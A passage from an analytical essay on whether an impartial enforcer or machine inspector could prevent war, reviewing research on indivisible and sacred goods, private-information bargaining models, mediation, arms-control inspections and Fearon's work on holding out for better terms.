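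Fairness is a better explanation. According to *Dividing the indivisible* (Wintein and Heilmann, 2018), philosophical theories of fairness divide a good in proportion to the strength of each party's claim, whereas Powell's lottery sets each party's chance of winning in proportion to its military strength. A government that believes a territory is rightfully its own may find a 40% chance insulting, even if it trusts the enforcer completely. But it could object to a 40% share of something divisible for the same reason, so the objection is to bargaining by strength in general.

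More often, states have divided the rights to something without dividing the thing itself. After the Second World War, the four occupying powers ran the centre of Vienna through a joint council with a rotating chair. The countries with claims to Antarctica agreed in 1959 to use it only for science. Several countries claimed the Arctic archipelago of Spitsbergen, but a 1920 treaty gave it to Norway, which was closest. Young thinks the others accepted this because they preferred getting nothing to leaving the question open. An enforcer could make arrangements like these safer. But none of the three places was holy to anyone or central to a people's identity.

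### Holy places and homelands

In *War on Sacred Grounds*, the political scientist Ron Hassner (2025) studies disputes over venerated places, including Jerusalem and the Indian town of Ayodhya. In *holy places*, his summary of the book, he argues that such sites are especially prone to conflict because both religious and political actors value them and they cannot be divided. Failure to agree on the Temple Mount, or Haram el-Sharif, led to the clashes of 2000, and rival Hindu and Muslim claims at Ayodhya ended in the destruction of the mosque there in 1992.

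Yet Hassner also describes compromises that reduced conflict, in Jerusalem in 1967 and in Mecca in 1979. *Mine, Mine, All Mine*, an article in the Jewish magazine *Moment*, explains how sovereignty over the Temple Mount could be separated into site administration, access, prayer, security and dispute resolution. It adds that many Jews and Arabs nonetheless feel they must show who is in charge. If so, they could still fight over who owns the site even if they shared every practical use of it.

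Land may be easier to divide than a shrine. The anthropologist Richard Sosis argues in *Why Sacred Lands Are Not Indivisible* that believers hold an abstract idea of their sacred land, which must stay whole but often has little in common with the actual territory. From 1972, successive Israeli governments proclaimed Gaza eternally united with Israel. Israel nevertheless handed the government of Gaza to the Palestine Liberation Organization in 1993 and dismantled the Israeli settlements there in 2005.

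Hassner's argument has more force if consenting to the loss of a holy place is itself a wrong. People who enter a lottery for a shrine have agreed that they might give it up, which people who lose one in battle have not. Suppose that both peoples count such an agreement as a loss of 0.15. A will then insist on at least a 0.63 chance of getting the site and B on at least 0.47. These add up to more than 1, so no lottery is acceptable to both. If only A's people feel this way, a lottery that gives A a chance between 0.63 and 0.68 would still work. Enforcing the result does not reduce this moral loss. An enforcer could still deter both sides from attacking, which would leave the site with its present holder without requiring anyone to agree to give it up.

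In *Uncommon Ground* (2006), Stacie Goddard argues that a territory becomes indivisible through the way leaders justify their claims to it. They choose arguments to gain an advantage, but these can trap them in positions where they cannot recognise the other side's claim as legitimate. She argues that Ulster became indivisible in this way during the struggle over Irish self-rule, and that this was not inevitable. Attachment to an undivided place can also keep the peace. Discussing Goddard's work in *Territoriality and Beyond* (2009) on the blog Duck of Minerva, Charli Carpenter cites the Bosnian city of Tuzla, which avoided major ethnic clashes during the Yugoslav wars because its mayor and people saw themselves as citizens of one city.

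If Goddard is right, an enforcer that arrives late in a dispute will find leaders who can't accept an enforceable deal because of what they have already told their supporters. Hassner gives another reason for acting early in *The Path to Intractability*. He argues that as a territorial dispute ages, people increasingly see the territory as a single whole, its boundaries become clearer, and substitutes for it become harder to find. Neither argument shows that an enforcer present from the start would fail.

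In *Indivisible Territory and Ethnic War* (2001), Monica Toft explains why ethnic minorities and states fight over land with little economic value. For an ethnic group, a homeland is part of its identity and cannot be traded. A state with many ethnic groups fears that if it lets one secede, others will demand the same. War is likely when a group demands independence and the state refuses to set the precedent.

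Toft tested this on a data set of politically active minorities, scoring each group's rebellion between 1985 and 1998 from 0 (none) to 7 (protracted civil war). Groups that formed a majority in their own region averaged 2.78. Groups concentrated in a region where they were a minority averaged about 1.2, dispersed groups 0.7 and urban groups 0.3. Regional majorities accounted for 78% of the groups in large-scale rebellion. The evidence on precedent is weaker. Her measure of how many potential secessionists a state faces had no statistically significant effect, perhaps because 91% of the groups lived in states with at least three regionally concentrated groups. She relies more on a comparison within Russia. The Tatars, who were dispersed, settled for a treaty with Moscow in February 1994, while the Chechens, who were concentrated, held out for independence, and Russian troops invaded that December.

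These results fit Toft's theory, but they also fit Powell's. Regional majorities are better able to fight, and they have more to fear from a government that grants autonomy and later withdraws it. Toft points out that Algerians, North Vietnamese, Bengalis, Palestinians and Chechens all refused compensation. They may have thought nothing could make up for losing their homelands, or they may have doubted the promises. We could tell which only from their response to an offer with a reliable guarantee. The fear of setting a precedent is also partly a fear of being unable to stop the next secession. An enforcer that protected existing borders would reduce that fear, but it would harm minorities with good reasons to leave.

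Toft's own example of Kosovo shows that superior force can make a government give up territory but may not make its people accept the loss. In 1999 the Yugoslav government gave up control of the province under threat of destruction by NATO, but Serbs refused to consider it lost.

### Experiments on sacred values

The best evidence that some people would refuse a deal that would benefit them comes from Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007), in *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*. They surveyed 601 Jewish settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students, half of whom identified with Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. They classed respondents as moral absolutists if they rejected any trade over the issue, however much their people would gain. By this definition, 46% of the settlers, 54% of the students and about 80% of the refugees were moral absolutists.

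Each participant responded to one of three randomly assigned versions of a hypothetical peace deal. One version contained a painful compromise, another added a material benefit, and the last added a symbolic concession by the other side. Each group saw more than one set of deals, and the table shows one set per group.

| Group | Painful compromise | Added material benefit | Added symbolic concession |
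|---|---|---|---|
| Settlers | Israel gives up 99% of the West Bank | The United States pays Israel $1 billion a year for 100 years | Palestinians give up their claim to a right of return |
| Students | Palestinians give up sovereignty over East Jerusalem | Israel pays each Palestinian family $1,000 a year for 10 years | Israel declares that it gives up its sacred right to the West Bank |
| Refugees | Palestinians recognise the Jewish people's right to Israel, and refugees settle only in a Palestinian state | Palestinians live in peace and prosperity, free from fear of Israeli violence | Israel symbolically recognises the historic legitimacy of the right of return |

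The material benefit reduced anger and support for violent opposition among non-absolutists, as bargaining theory would predict, but increased both among absolutists. Scott Atran reports in a 2018 article for the Library of Social Science that material offers can also backfire among Indonesians, Indians, Afghans and Iranians.

The material benefit offered to the refugees in the table, and to settlers in another version of the survey, was a life free from the other side's violence. A successful enforcer would provide the same benefit, yet offering it made absolutists more hostile to the deal. The benefits of enforcement therefore don't by themselves win over the people most committed to a dispute, and advertising those benefits could increase their opposition.

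The symbolic concessions had the opposite effect. They roughly halved the odds of intense anger and disgust among absolutist students and cut the odds of intense support for violence among absolutist settlers to a quarter, without making people more confident that the deal would be carried out. Absolutists would evidently accept some terms more readily than others, but they were responding to recognition of their claims. An enforcer can make a government keep to a payment schedule much more easily than it can make an apology sincere.

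It is hard to infer from these experiments how states would behave. The deals were hypothetical, and the researchers measured feelings and stated support for violence, not actions. They did not offer participants a lottery or threaten them with a penalty. Ginges and Atran note elsewhere that sacred causes usually move only a small part of a population to violence, and Sosis finds that most people who profess extreme devotion to sacred land do not act on it. A government can sometimes sign a deal that its absolutists hate. But a few violent people can do a lot of damage, and an enforcer that punishes states may do little to deter them.

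### When each side values the other's loss

Fearon noted that war would not be wasteful if states enjoyed it for its own sake. A similar problem arises if a state counts its rival's loss as a gain.

In the example of A and B, suppose that each state values a loss of 1 by its rival as a gain of 0.5 for itself. The range of draws acceptable to both then narrows from those giving A a chance of 0.48 to 0.68 to those giving it about 0.55 to 0.61. If each values the rival's loss as highly as its own gain, the range disappears. Spite on one side alone does not eliminate the range. If A values B's losses at twice their size and B is indifferent to A's, both still accept a draw that gives A a chance between 0.61 and 0.68. With these assumptions, the range disappears only when the product of the two weights reaches 1.

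Beyond that point an enforcer could still prevent war, but both sides would resent it. Suppose each state weights the other's losses at 1.5, and they draw lots with a 0.58 chance for A. Each would gain 0.05 by fighting instead, so a penalty slightly above 0.05 would deter both. Neither would have agreed to the enforcer, so someone else would have to impose it.

Such hatred need not be permanent. Ginges and colleagues asked refugees whether they felt joy on hearing of a suicide attack, a nearly direct measure of spite. A symbolic Israeli concession roughly halved the odds that absolutists would report joy. What looks like a fixed desire to see the other side suffer may therefore be partly a response to the terms offered.

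### Who controls supreme force

Bartelson (2011), in *On the Indivisibility of Sovereignty*, notes that indivisibility has long been a defining characteristic of sovereignty, and quotes Hans Morgenthau's view that two authorities cannot both be sovereign over the same territory. This definition doesn't prove that states can never share power. But military supremacy poses a practical problem that ordinary territory does not, because compensating the loser is worth little when whoever holds supremacy can take back anything promised.

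A lottery for supremacy is no easier to carry out. If B loses the draw, it has to disarm, but until it does, it can still fight for an expected 0.32. A third party strong enough to stop B from fighting would already have the supremacy that A and B were competing for, so the enforcer that Powell's solution needs can't exist when supremacy is the stake.

The states could hand their forces to a machine before it drew the lot. The loser could then no longer fight, but both states would have to trust the machine before they knew the result. They might prefer to share control instead, as the occupying powers did in Vienna. For example, they could require both states' consent before the machine used force. But such rules bring disputes of their own, and a machine that needs A's consent before it acts cannot punish A, so B would lose much of the protection it wanted from an enforcer.

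## Models of private information when agreements are binding

An enforcer can hold states to an agreement only after they have made one. As in Slantchev's example of the $10 billion territory, a state that is unsure of its rival may deliberately make an offer that the rival might reject. A guarantee that both sides will honour any accepted offer does not prevent this.

### A gamble that enforcement does not prevent

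Suppose A and B dispute a prize worth 1, and war would destroy 0.2 of it. A knows whether its chance of winning is 0.4 or 0.7, but B knows only that the two are equally likely. War is worth 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 to a weak A and 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 to a strong A. B makes a single offer, and if A rejects it, they fight. An enforcer will hold both to any offer A accepts.

If B offers 0.56, A accepts whatever its strength, and B keeps 0.44. If B offers 0.32, a weak A accepts and B keeps 0.68, but a strong A fights, which leaves B with an expected 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. Since A is equally likely to be weak or strong, the low offer gives B an average of 0.46, which is more than 0.44, so B makes that offer and accepts a one-half chance of war. B would offer 0.56 only if it thought the probability that A was strong was above about 55%.

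Now suppose a third party can measure A's strength and report it truthfully. B offers 0.32 to a weak A and 0.56 to a strong one, and they never fight. B's expected share rises from 0.46 to 0.56. A gets what it would have got without the measurement, so B receives the whole benefit of avoiding war. A has no reason to welcome the measurement unless B shares the gain, and it has a good reason to refuse if the measurement would also reveal how it plans to fight.

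If the third party can't measure A's strength but can impose a division that both have agreed to accept, a strong A will insist on at least 0.56. B expects 0.36 on average from an immediate war, so it would rather let A have up to 0.64 than fight. Any share for A from 0.56 to 0.64 would keep the peace. But the best of these divisions for B leaves it only 0.44, and it can instead make its low offer, which is worth 0.46 to it, so B would decline the third party's help.

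An enforcer could prevent this war without learning anything about A, by threatening both sides with a punishment so heavy that neither would fight. But if B still made the only offer, A would have to accept whatever B chose to give it, even if A was strong, so someone would also have to decide the terms.

### When no contract can guarantee peace

B gambles partly because it gets to make a single final offer. To find out whether some other way of negotiating would always prevent war, economists use mechanism design, the study of which rules produce a given outcome when people know things that others do not. By a result called the revelation principle, any bargaining procedure has an equivalent in which each side privately reports what it knows to a neutral party, which then applies a fixed rule, and neither side gains by lying. So if no such rule guarantees peace, no form of negotiation can.

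In 1983, Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite studied a seller and a buyer who each know privately how much they value a good, when the buyer may value it less than the seller does. They proved that no procedure both sides would willingly join can ensure a trade whenever the buyer values the good more. The buyer gains by understating how much it values the good and the seller by overstating, so some worthwhile trades fail. Disputes between states might be easier to settle, since both sides know that a peaceful settlement would leave more to share.

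Even a binding contract cannot guarantee peace if war is not destructive enough, according to *Conflict and the Social Contract* (Bester and Wärneryd, 2006). The paper models a contract of the kind a "Hobbesian Sovereign" might offer two states. Each state knows its own strength but not the other's, and the two strengths are statistically independent. Both states know what fraction of the prize war would destroy and care only about their expected share. They decide whether to sign after learning their own strength.

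A contract that always keeps the peace can't reward a state for being strong. If it did, a weak state would claim to be strong, and the contract could not punish the lie. Each state must therefore expect the same share whatever its strength, and that share must be at least what it would expect from war at its strongest. A contract can guarantee peace only if the amounts the two states would each expect from war at their strongest add up to no more than the prize.

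In the example, a strong A needs 0.56 of the prize and B needs 0.36. These add up to 0.92, so a peaceful contract exists. If war destroyed only 0.1 of the prize, they would need 0.63 and 0.405, which add up to more than 1, and no contract could guarantee peace. A contract can guarantee peace only if war destroys at least about 13% of the prize.

The problem is worse when both sides have private information. Suppose war destroys 20% of the prize, each state is equally likely to be weak or strong, a strong state has a 0.8 chance of beating a weak one, and equals have even chances. A strong state that doesn't know its opponent's strength has a 0.65 chance of winning the remaining 0.8 of the prize, so it expects 0.65 × 0.8 = 0.52 from war. Two strong states would each insist on at least 0.52, which adds up to more than the whole prize, although war between them would be worth only 0.4 to each.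 War would have to destroy at least 23% of the prize before any contract could guarantee peace. If it destroyed more than half, an equal split would always work, whatever the states' possible strengths.

When no contract can guarantee peace, the best one leaves some chance of war to discourage weak states from claiming to be strong. Bester and Wärneryd calculate the lowest possible chance of war when each state has four equally likely levels of strength and the strongest almost always beats the weakest.

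| Share of the prize that war destroys | Chance of war under the best contract |
|---|---|
| 27% | 11% |
| 25% | 21% |
| 20% | 41% |
| 15% | 53% |
| 10% | 83% |

The uncertainty in this example is extreme, since real governments usually have some idea whether a rival is four times stronger than they thought. But better enforcement would not lower these figures, because the contract already binds everyone who signs it. They would fall if the states had better information, or if they signed before learning their own strength. At that earlier stage, two states with equal prospects each expect 0.4 of the prize from a war that destroys a fifth of it, so both would commit to an equal split, which gives each 0.5.

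### Uncertainty about resolve and about strength

States can be unsure both how much a rival minds the costs of war and how well it would fight. *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining* (Fey and Ramsay, 2011) shows that these two kinds of uncertainty have very different effects. The paper assumes that agreements are voluntary, so either state can reject a settlement and fight, even after learning something about its opponent from the proposed terms.

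If the states' costs of war are the only private information, some institution can guarantee peace. Suppose everyone knows that state A has a 0.65 chance of winning a war against state B. If an arbitrator proposes giving A 0.65 of what is in dispute and B 0.35, each state gets a share equal to its chance of victory without the cost of fighting, so both accept whatever their costs are. Fey and Ramsay show that every institution that guarantees peace must ignore the states' private costs in a similar way, at least when those costs could be as low as zero. More resolved states, meaning those with lower costs, can do better than less resolved ones only if there is some risk of war.

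But states may not choose such an institution. In Slantchev's example, A expects $8.35 billion from demanding the whole territory and risking war. A settlement based on the odds of winning a war would give it only $6.5 billion, so A would accept it only if A could not make that demand or received something in return for giving it up.

When strength is private and the costs of war are low, Fey and Ramsay find that no negotiating procedure can guarantee peace. Suppose the two states are still equally likely to be weak or strong, but war imposes a fixed cost on each instead of destroying part of the prize. A strong state thinks it has a 0.65 chance of winning, so for both to accept an equal split, war must cost each at least 0.15.

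An outside party can sometimes prevent war by subsidizing a settlement. When war destroys a fifth of a prize worth 1, two strong states each want 0.52, so an outsider that added 0.04 could satisfy both. It would have to pay this in every dispute, including those between weak states, because it could not tell which states needed the money. An enforcer with a budget and the willingness to spend it could therefore prevent wars that an enforcer with only an army could not.

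These results are fairly encouraging for inspection by machines or humans. An instrument probably couldn't measure a government's willingness to suffer losses, but a peaceful settlement doesn't require anyone to measure it. Military strength matters more for reaching a settlement, and inspectors can observe at least part of it by counting weapons and watching exercises. They would learn much less about the quality of a general's plans or whether troops would obey orders.

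### What the power to impose terms adds

An arbitrator can impose terms on states that have agreed to arbitration, while a mediator can only recommend them. *Mediation and Peace* (Hörner, Morelli and Squintani, 2015) proves that, in its model, the best mediator still prevents exactly as many wars as an arbitrator can.

In one model, two states, each either weak or strong, first report their strength privately to a third party. The third party is unbiased, has no information or money of its own, and wants to make war as unlikely as possible. It can also commit to walking away after hearing the reports, in which case the states fight.

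In one example, strong and weak states are equally common, a strong state has a 0.8 chance of beating a weak one, and war destroys 0.2 of the prize. The best arbitrator splits the prize equally between two weak states and gives a strong state about 0.6 against a weak one. If both states report that they are strong, it imposes an equal split in three cases out of seven and leaves them to fight in the other four. Overall, one dispute in seven ends in war. This risk deters weak states from claiming to be strong, because they might then have to fight a strong state, and that war would be worth only 0.16 to them.

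A mediator can't copy these terms. A strong state that received an offer of 0.6 would know that its opponent was weak, and would fight for an expected 0.64. The mediator therefore sometimes hides the opponent's weakness. When a strong state faces a weak one, the mediator recommends 0.64 for the strong state about 69% of the time and an equal split otherwise. It also recommends an equal split to two strong states as often as the arbitrator would impose one.

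A strong state that receives an equal offer therefore can't tell whether its opponent is weak or strong. Given how often the mediator makes this offer in each case, there is a 5/12 chance that the opponent is weak, in which case war would be worth 0.64, and a 7/12 chance that it is strong, in which case war would be worth 0.4. War is worth 0.5 on average, the same as the offer, so the strong state accepts. It does as well overall as under arbitration, and the chance of war is again one in seven.

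Confidentiality makes this possible. If the states tell each other directly whether they are strong, a weak state has more to lose by admitting its weakness, so a greater risk of war is needed to keep it honest. With the same numbers, truthful direct talks can reduce war to about 21% of disputes at best. Hörner and colleagues suggest this is one reason mediation is so common. They cite a data set in which third parties mediated 30% of international crises between 1918 and 2001, and 46% of those after 1989.

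The result depends on the third party's ability to walk away. Once two states have both reported that they are strong, a mediator who cares about peace will want to propose an equal split, which would give each 0.5 instead of the 0.4 they expect from fighting each other. But if states knew that the mediator would always propose this, every weak state would claim to be strong. Hörner and colleagues show that states would not agree to an arbitrator that could never walk away. In the example, a strong state would expect 0.5 from such an arbitrator and 0.52 from war. They also argue that a mediator who cannot commit to walking away does no better than direct talks.

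A machine with a fixed rule might make the commitment more credibly than a diplomat could. But its designers would have to instruct it to let two strong states fight in four cases out of seven, even though it had identified a settlement that both would prefer to war. Governments would face great pressure to override the rule, and if states expected an override, the rule would no longer deter lies.

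If the machine could measure strength, it wouldn't have to let anyone fight. It could give equally strong states equal shares, and give a strong state a 0.64 share against a weak one. Every state would accept these terms without enforcement, because none could do better by fighting the opponent it actually faced. For solving the information problem, the ability to measure strength is therefore more useful than the power to impose terms without knowing how strong each state is.

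None of this makes enforcement unnecessary for solving the commitment problem, because Hörner and colleagues' model leaves that problem out. In the model, the dispute ends once both sides accept the terms, and neither side grows stronger afterwards.

### How the prospect of a settlement affects arming

So far the states' forces have been fixed, but governments that expect a third party to settle their disputes may arm differently beforehand. A strong state gets better terms from a weak one, but it risks war if its opponent turns out to be strong too. Anything that makes this war less likely also makes arming less risky.

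*Dispute Resolution Institutions and Strategic Militarization* (2019), by Adam Meirowitz, Massimo Morelli, Kristopher Ramsay and Francesco Squintani, models how peace talks and mediation affect states' decisions to arm. In the model, direct peace talks make war less likely at any given level of arms, but they also encourage states to arm, and the added arming can outweigh the benefit. Mediation that keeps the states' reports confidential settles disputes effectively while keeping arming low.

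In the example above, the form of settlement affects whether states arm. If half of all opponents are strong, a strong state expects about 0.53 from direct talks and a weak state expects 0.43, so strength is worth about 0.1. With the best mediator or arbitrator, a strong state expects 0.52 and a weak one about 0.45, so strength is worth only about 0.07. If becoming strong costs 0.08, a state will arm if it expects direct talks but not if it expects mediation. An enforcer that always imposed an equal split would make strength worthless in negotiations, but states that had already armed would refuse to join.

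More arms can also make a guaranteed peace possible. Bester and Wärneryd find that the scope for a peaceful contract grows as states become more likely to be strong, because each then expects less from attacking the other. In the example, if 80% of states were strong instead of 50%, even a strong state would expect only about 0.45 from war and would accept an equal split. But every state would have paid for arms that did not improve its position against its rivals, which is the waste arms control aims to prevent.

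### Inspections that help an attacker

It is puzzling that states so rarely let others establish the facts, given how useful this is. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) cites figures that put the world's military spending in 2016 at $2.7 trillion, most of which states decided without any agreed limits. The usual explanation is that states fear secret cheating, but Coe and Vaynman think this is incomplete, because a state can prove that it is complying by letting inspectors go wherever they need to. They show that if inspections revealed only whether a state was arming, some agreement would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat.

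Their explanation is that inspections reveal more than whether a state is complying. An inspector who checks a base for banned missiles also learns where its guards stand and how many legal missiles it has. An agreement can therefore last only if inspectors see enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspected state's rival would rather use the information than keep the agreement.

In their model, the more likely secret weapons work is to succeed, the more of it inspectors must detect. Suppose a year of such work costs a state 0.02 and has a 10% chance of success. Success would leave the state 3 better off than if the agreement collapsed, while keeping the agreement is worth 1 more than collapse. Cheating then gains the state an average of 0.1 × 3 − 0.02 = 0.28, before counting the possible loss of the agreement. The state loses the agreement if the weapon succeeds, because the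 other side then finds out, or if inspectors detect the work first. Deterring cheating requires the chance of that loss to be at least 28%, so inspectors must detect at least 20% of failed attempts each year. If the chance of success doubles, they must detect nearly half. A state with advanced nuclear technology therefore needs closer inspection, because its secret work is more likely to succeed.

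Inspections can endanger the inspected state like the shifts in power that Powell analysed, and the same threshold applies. If two states start with even chances of winning and war would destroy a fifth of the prize, no agreement is possible when inspections would raise the other side's chance of winning by more than 0.25, because the inspected state would do better to expel the inspectors and fight. The threshold is lower if the inspected state could arm after expelling them.

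Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in Iraq after 1991, in the negotiations between the world wars and in the Cold War. The arms races in these three settings account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. The trade-off therefore arose in some of the most expensive cases, though the 40% figure doesn't measure how much arming it caused.

The office that hid Iraq's weapons programmes also protected Saddam Hussein. Inspectors could not rule out a hidden programme without questioning its staff and searching his palaces, but doing so would also have helped anyone planning to overthrow him. The United States was supporting such plans, and the CIA had reportedly used inspection visits to contact the plotters. Almost all the inspections that Iraq obstructed involved such sites, but American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons. Because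 Iraq had given up its programmes only temporarily, it would have needed permanent inspections even if Saddam had felt safe.

Between the wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. Battleships took years to build and spies could easily see them, so nobody needed inspectors. Factories that made civilian aircraft could quickly switch to bombers, and only intrusive inspections could have shown whether they had. Britain refused such inspections partly because they would have revealed how little it had in its arsenals. The First Lord of the Admiralty worried about exposing the "bareness of the cupboard", which would have made France doubt Britain's promise to defend it.

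During the Cold War, a proposed freeze on nuclear forces failed in 1964, but the superpowers agreed to the SALT I limits once satellites could verify them. Mobile intermediate-range missiles were harder to track from space. The United States first proposed inspections of any missile facility at any time, but then realised it could not accept Soviet inspectors on the same terms. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 became possible only after negotiators had designed narrower inspections.

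Reducing the danger of inspections doesn't make an agreement permanent. States later abandoned the 1987 treaty and two other agreements that had stabilised competition in Europe, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*. In 2023 Russia also suspended its part in the transparency measures of New START, a treaty on long-range nuclear weapons.

### An inspector that keeps secrets

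Coe and Vaynman say that a third party could in principle avoid the trade-off altogether by inspecting everything, including secret data, and reporting only whether a state was complying. The negotiators of the 1987 treaty used a simple version of this idea. The United States designed a sensor for a missile factory that could show whether a missile leaving it was of a banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. A machine inspector would extend this to whole military programmes.

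Coe and Vaynman give two reasons why a third party may fail at this. One state may doubt that the inspector would report a breach by the other, or may fear that its rival will steal what the inspector has seen, as reportedly happened with UN inspectors in Iraq. A machine might have no country and no career to advance, but the people who build, repair and update it would. It would also hold both sides' military secrets, which would make it a better target for spies than any single inspection team. The trade-off disappears only if both states believe the machine is secure against the other, including during repairs and updates. A state might reasonably want the machine to delete what it had seen after each verdict, although this would make mistakes harder to investigate.

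Even a secure machine reveals some information with each verdict. If a state could propose one limit after another on its rival's missiles and learn whether the rival complied with each, ten verdicts would be enough to find the exact size of any arsenal of up to 1,000 missiles. The states would therefore have to fix in advance which limits the machine would check and restrict how often anyone could change them.

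A finding that a state has broken the agreement is harder to handle than a finding that it has complied. If the machine reports only that there was a breach, the accused state will deny it, and other governments will have to decide whether to punish that state without seeing the evidence. If the machine shows them the evidence, it exposes the secrets it was supposed to protect. The machine could instead punish the breach itself, but then nobody else could check whether the punishment was deserved.

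False alarms make this worse. Suppose the machine detects 95% of breaches and wrongly accuses 2% of the states that comply. If only one inspection in a hundred involves a real breach, about two-thirds of its accusations will be wrong. Coe and Vaynman assume that compliant states are never falsely accused, and note that agreements become harder to sustain as false accusations become more common. A confidential second inspection, by a system without the first one's faults, could reduce false accusations.

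The machine must also have access to the right places, because its confidentiality doesn't help if a state hides a site from it. A state can disguise work most easily when the equipment also has civilian uses, and *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) observes that almost all technology does to some degree. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a project to build superintelligence, an AI system far better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks, would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI. Its authors think verification could therefore work as it has for some other weapons. But companies train commercial models on similar chips in similar data centres, so inspectors might have to look closely at a great deal of legitimate work. A machine that kept commercial secrets would help here, as long as companies and governments trusted it to do so.

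An enforcer with its own forces could make leaks less dangerous by punishing any state that used the information to attack. This would help against an open invasion, but much less against the threat Saddam feared, since it is hard to prove that a foreign government has given plotters details of a leader's security.

A machine that reports only compliance leaves much of the original information problem in place. In the first example, B gambled on a low offer because it did not know whether A's chance of winning was 0.4 or 0.7. A's strength may come from training, alliances or plans that break no arms agreement, so B could learn that A was compliant and still make the low offer. To prevent that war, the machine would have to use its information about A to propose terms. If it proposed 0.32 for a weak A and 0.56 for a strong one, B could infer A's strength from the proposal. The machine could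 hide A's strength by proposing 0.56 every time, but B would rather gamble than accept that.

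## Agreeing on the enforcer's rules and on joining

Even if two states knew each other's strength and a machine could enforce any treaty they signed, they would still have to agree on its terms. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, showed that better enforcement can make agreement harder, because a state that expects to live under a set of rules for a century has more reason to hold out for good ones than one that expects them to lapse within a year.

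### Holding out for better terms

Many theorists had treated international cooperation as a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which the main question is whether states can deter cheating. Fearon pointed out that states must first choose among many possible deals and that they disagree about which is best. In his model, two states therefore bargain over a deal first, and then play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which either may cheat on it.

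In the second phase, a deal holds if neither state would gain by cheating, given that the other will stop cooperating for good once it notices. Deals hold more easily when states care about later payoffs, detect cheating quickly, gain little from it, and suffer a lot without a deal. Between equally powerful states, equal terms are easier to enforce than unequal ones, because a state with a small share has less to lose by cheating.

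Suppose a deal yields 1 a year for two states to share. A state that cheats undetected gets 1.2 a year, each state loses 0.1 a year when they don't cooperate, and both discount the future at 10% a year. If cheating takes five years to discover, a deal will hold only if it gives each state at least 0.41 a year. If it takes one year, that minimum falls to about 0.02. Better enforcement lets states keep very unequal deals as well as fair ones, which gives them more to argue about.

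To keep the first phase simple, Fearon allows only two deals. Suppose one deal gives state 1 a share *x* = 0.6 and the other gives it *y* = 0.4, with the rest going to state 2. If neither deal would hold, the states have no reason to bargain seriously. If both would hold, each state refuses the deal it likes less and waits for the other state to give in.

Waiting another year costs a state 0.5, made up of the 0.4 it would have received under the worse deal and the 0.1 it loses without one. If the other state gives in, the reward is an extra 0.2 a year from then on, which is worth 0.2/*r*, where *r* is the discount rate. At a rate of 10% the reward is worth 2, so a state will wait only if the other has at least a 25% chance of giving in each year. At 1% the reward is worth 20, and a chance of 2.5% is enough. In equilibrium, each state gives in at exactly the rate that makes the other indifferent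 between waiting and conceding. The average delay is then

(*x* − *y*) / (*r*[1 + *c*<sub>1</sub> + *c*<sub>2</sub> − (*x* − *y*)]),

where *c*<sub>1</sub> and *c*<sub>2</sub> are what the two states lose each year without a deal. With these numbers the delay is 0.2/*r*, or 2 years at a discount rate of 10% and 20 years at 1%. (A long shadow of the future can also do harm when bargaining strength changes over time, a mechanism that Tingley, in *The Dark Side of the Future*, tested in the laboratory.)

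The states themselves would consider the 20-year standoff no worse than the 2-year one, because patient states mind waiting less. In both cases, each state expects to do only as well as if it had accepted the worse deal immediately. But the extra years matter if each one adds to the danger of war. If there were a 1% chance of accidental war each year and both governments ignored it, the chance of war before they settled would be about 2% at the higher discount rate and 17% at the lower one.

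### Evidence from arms control and trade

Fearon's main evidence comes from the early Cold War. In the 1950s the Soviet Union rejected inspections on its soil, and the Truman and Eisenhower administrations said arms control without them was unenforceable. Little serious bargaining took place, as the model predicts. The two sides then spent six years discussing a ban on all nuclear tests and disagreed about how many inspections to allow. In 1963 they settled for a ban that left out underground tests, because each side could easily tell if the other resumed testing in the atmosphere.

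The superpowers could use satellites to verify and enforce SALT I, but they still argued over its terms. The main obstacles to the agreement were the number and placement of anti-missile systems, which offensive missiles to count, and how many each side could have.

Fearon also thinks monitoring was less of an obstacle in the 1950s than American officials claimed. In June 1955 Dulles wrote that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely. He thought this gave the United States its "maximum bargaining power", which he did not want to give up without getting much in return. He expected the Soviets to give in first and thought the result would be worth the cost of the arms race. Another scholar, Matthew Evangelista, concluded that most American officials preferred an unrestrained arms race to any agreement they could conceive of. If so, there was no acceptable agreement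 for the two sides to delay by holding out for better terms. Dulles's memo supports Fearon's reading of Dulles, but it is weaker evidence about the generals and officials around him.

Trade talks follow a similar pattern. Fearon reports that the three most recent rounds of world trade negotiations when he wrote had all stalled over who would make the final concessions, while enforcement caused much less trouble. In the Kennedy Round, the key concessions came in May 1967, just before the US government's negotiating authority ran out. But Fearon warns against concluding that enforcement rarely matters. States seldom negotiate seriously over deals they expect to fail, so the record of negotiations leaves out many cases where enforcement was the obstacle.

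The evidence is weaker for Fearon's most surprising claim, that patience prolongs disputes. Both superpowers were patient for most of the Cold War, so their rivalry offers no comparison with impatient states. Fearon instead compares kinds of agreement. States quickly agree to support a currency for a few weeks, but can argue for decades over borders that they expect to be permanent. Russia and Japan, for example, have lost trade and investment over their dispute about the Kuril Islands. The contrast fits the model, but borders differ from currency interventions in many other ways. As the dispute over holy places showed, people can refuse to compromise over land for reasons unrelated to how long a settlement would last.

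### What rivals would argue about

Several treaties could make war unprofitable and save both sides money, but each would favour one side. In a 1991 article that Fearon discusses, the political scientist Stephen Krasner argued that states struggle over such choices more often than with cheating. His evidence came from international communications, where the more powerful states usually got the rules they wanted and the rules changed when power shifted. An enforcer that never lapsed might prevent later changes, so states would have more reason to struggle over the original rules.

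States would first have to decide which distribution of territory and arms the enforcer should protect. A rule that protected whatever each state now holds would leave the Kuril Islands with Russia for good. In the example of the rising state R and the declining state D, D would like to freeze today's balance of power, in which the two are equal, while R would prefer to wait until it has a 0.8 chance of winning a war. Fearon's model holds the states' strength fixed, but here R grows stronger while the two negotiate, so D might attack instead of continuing to negotiate.

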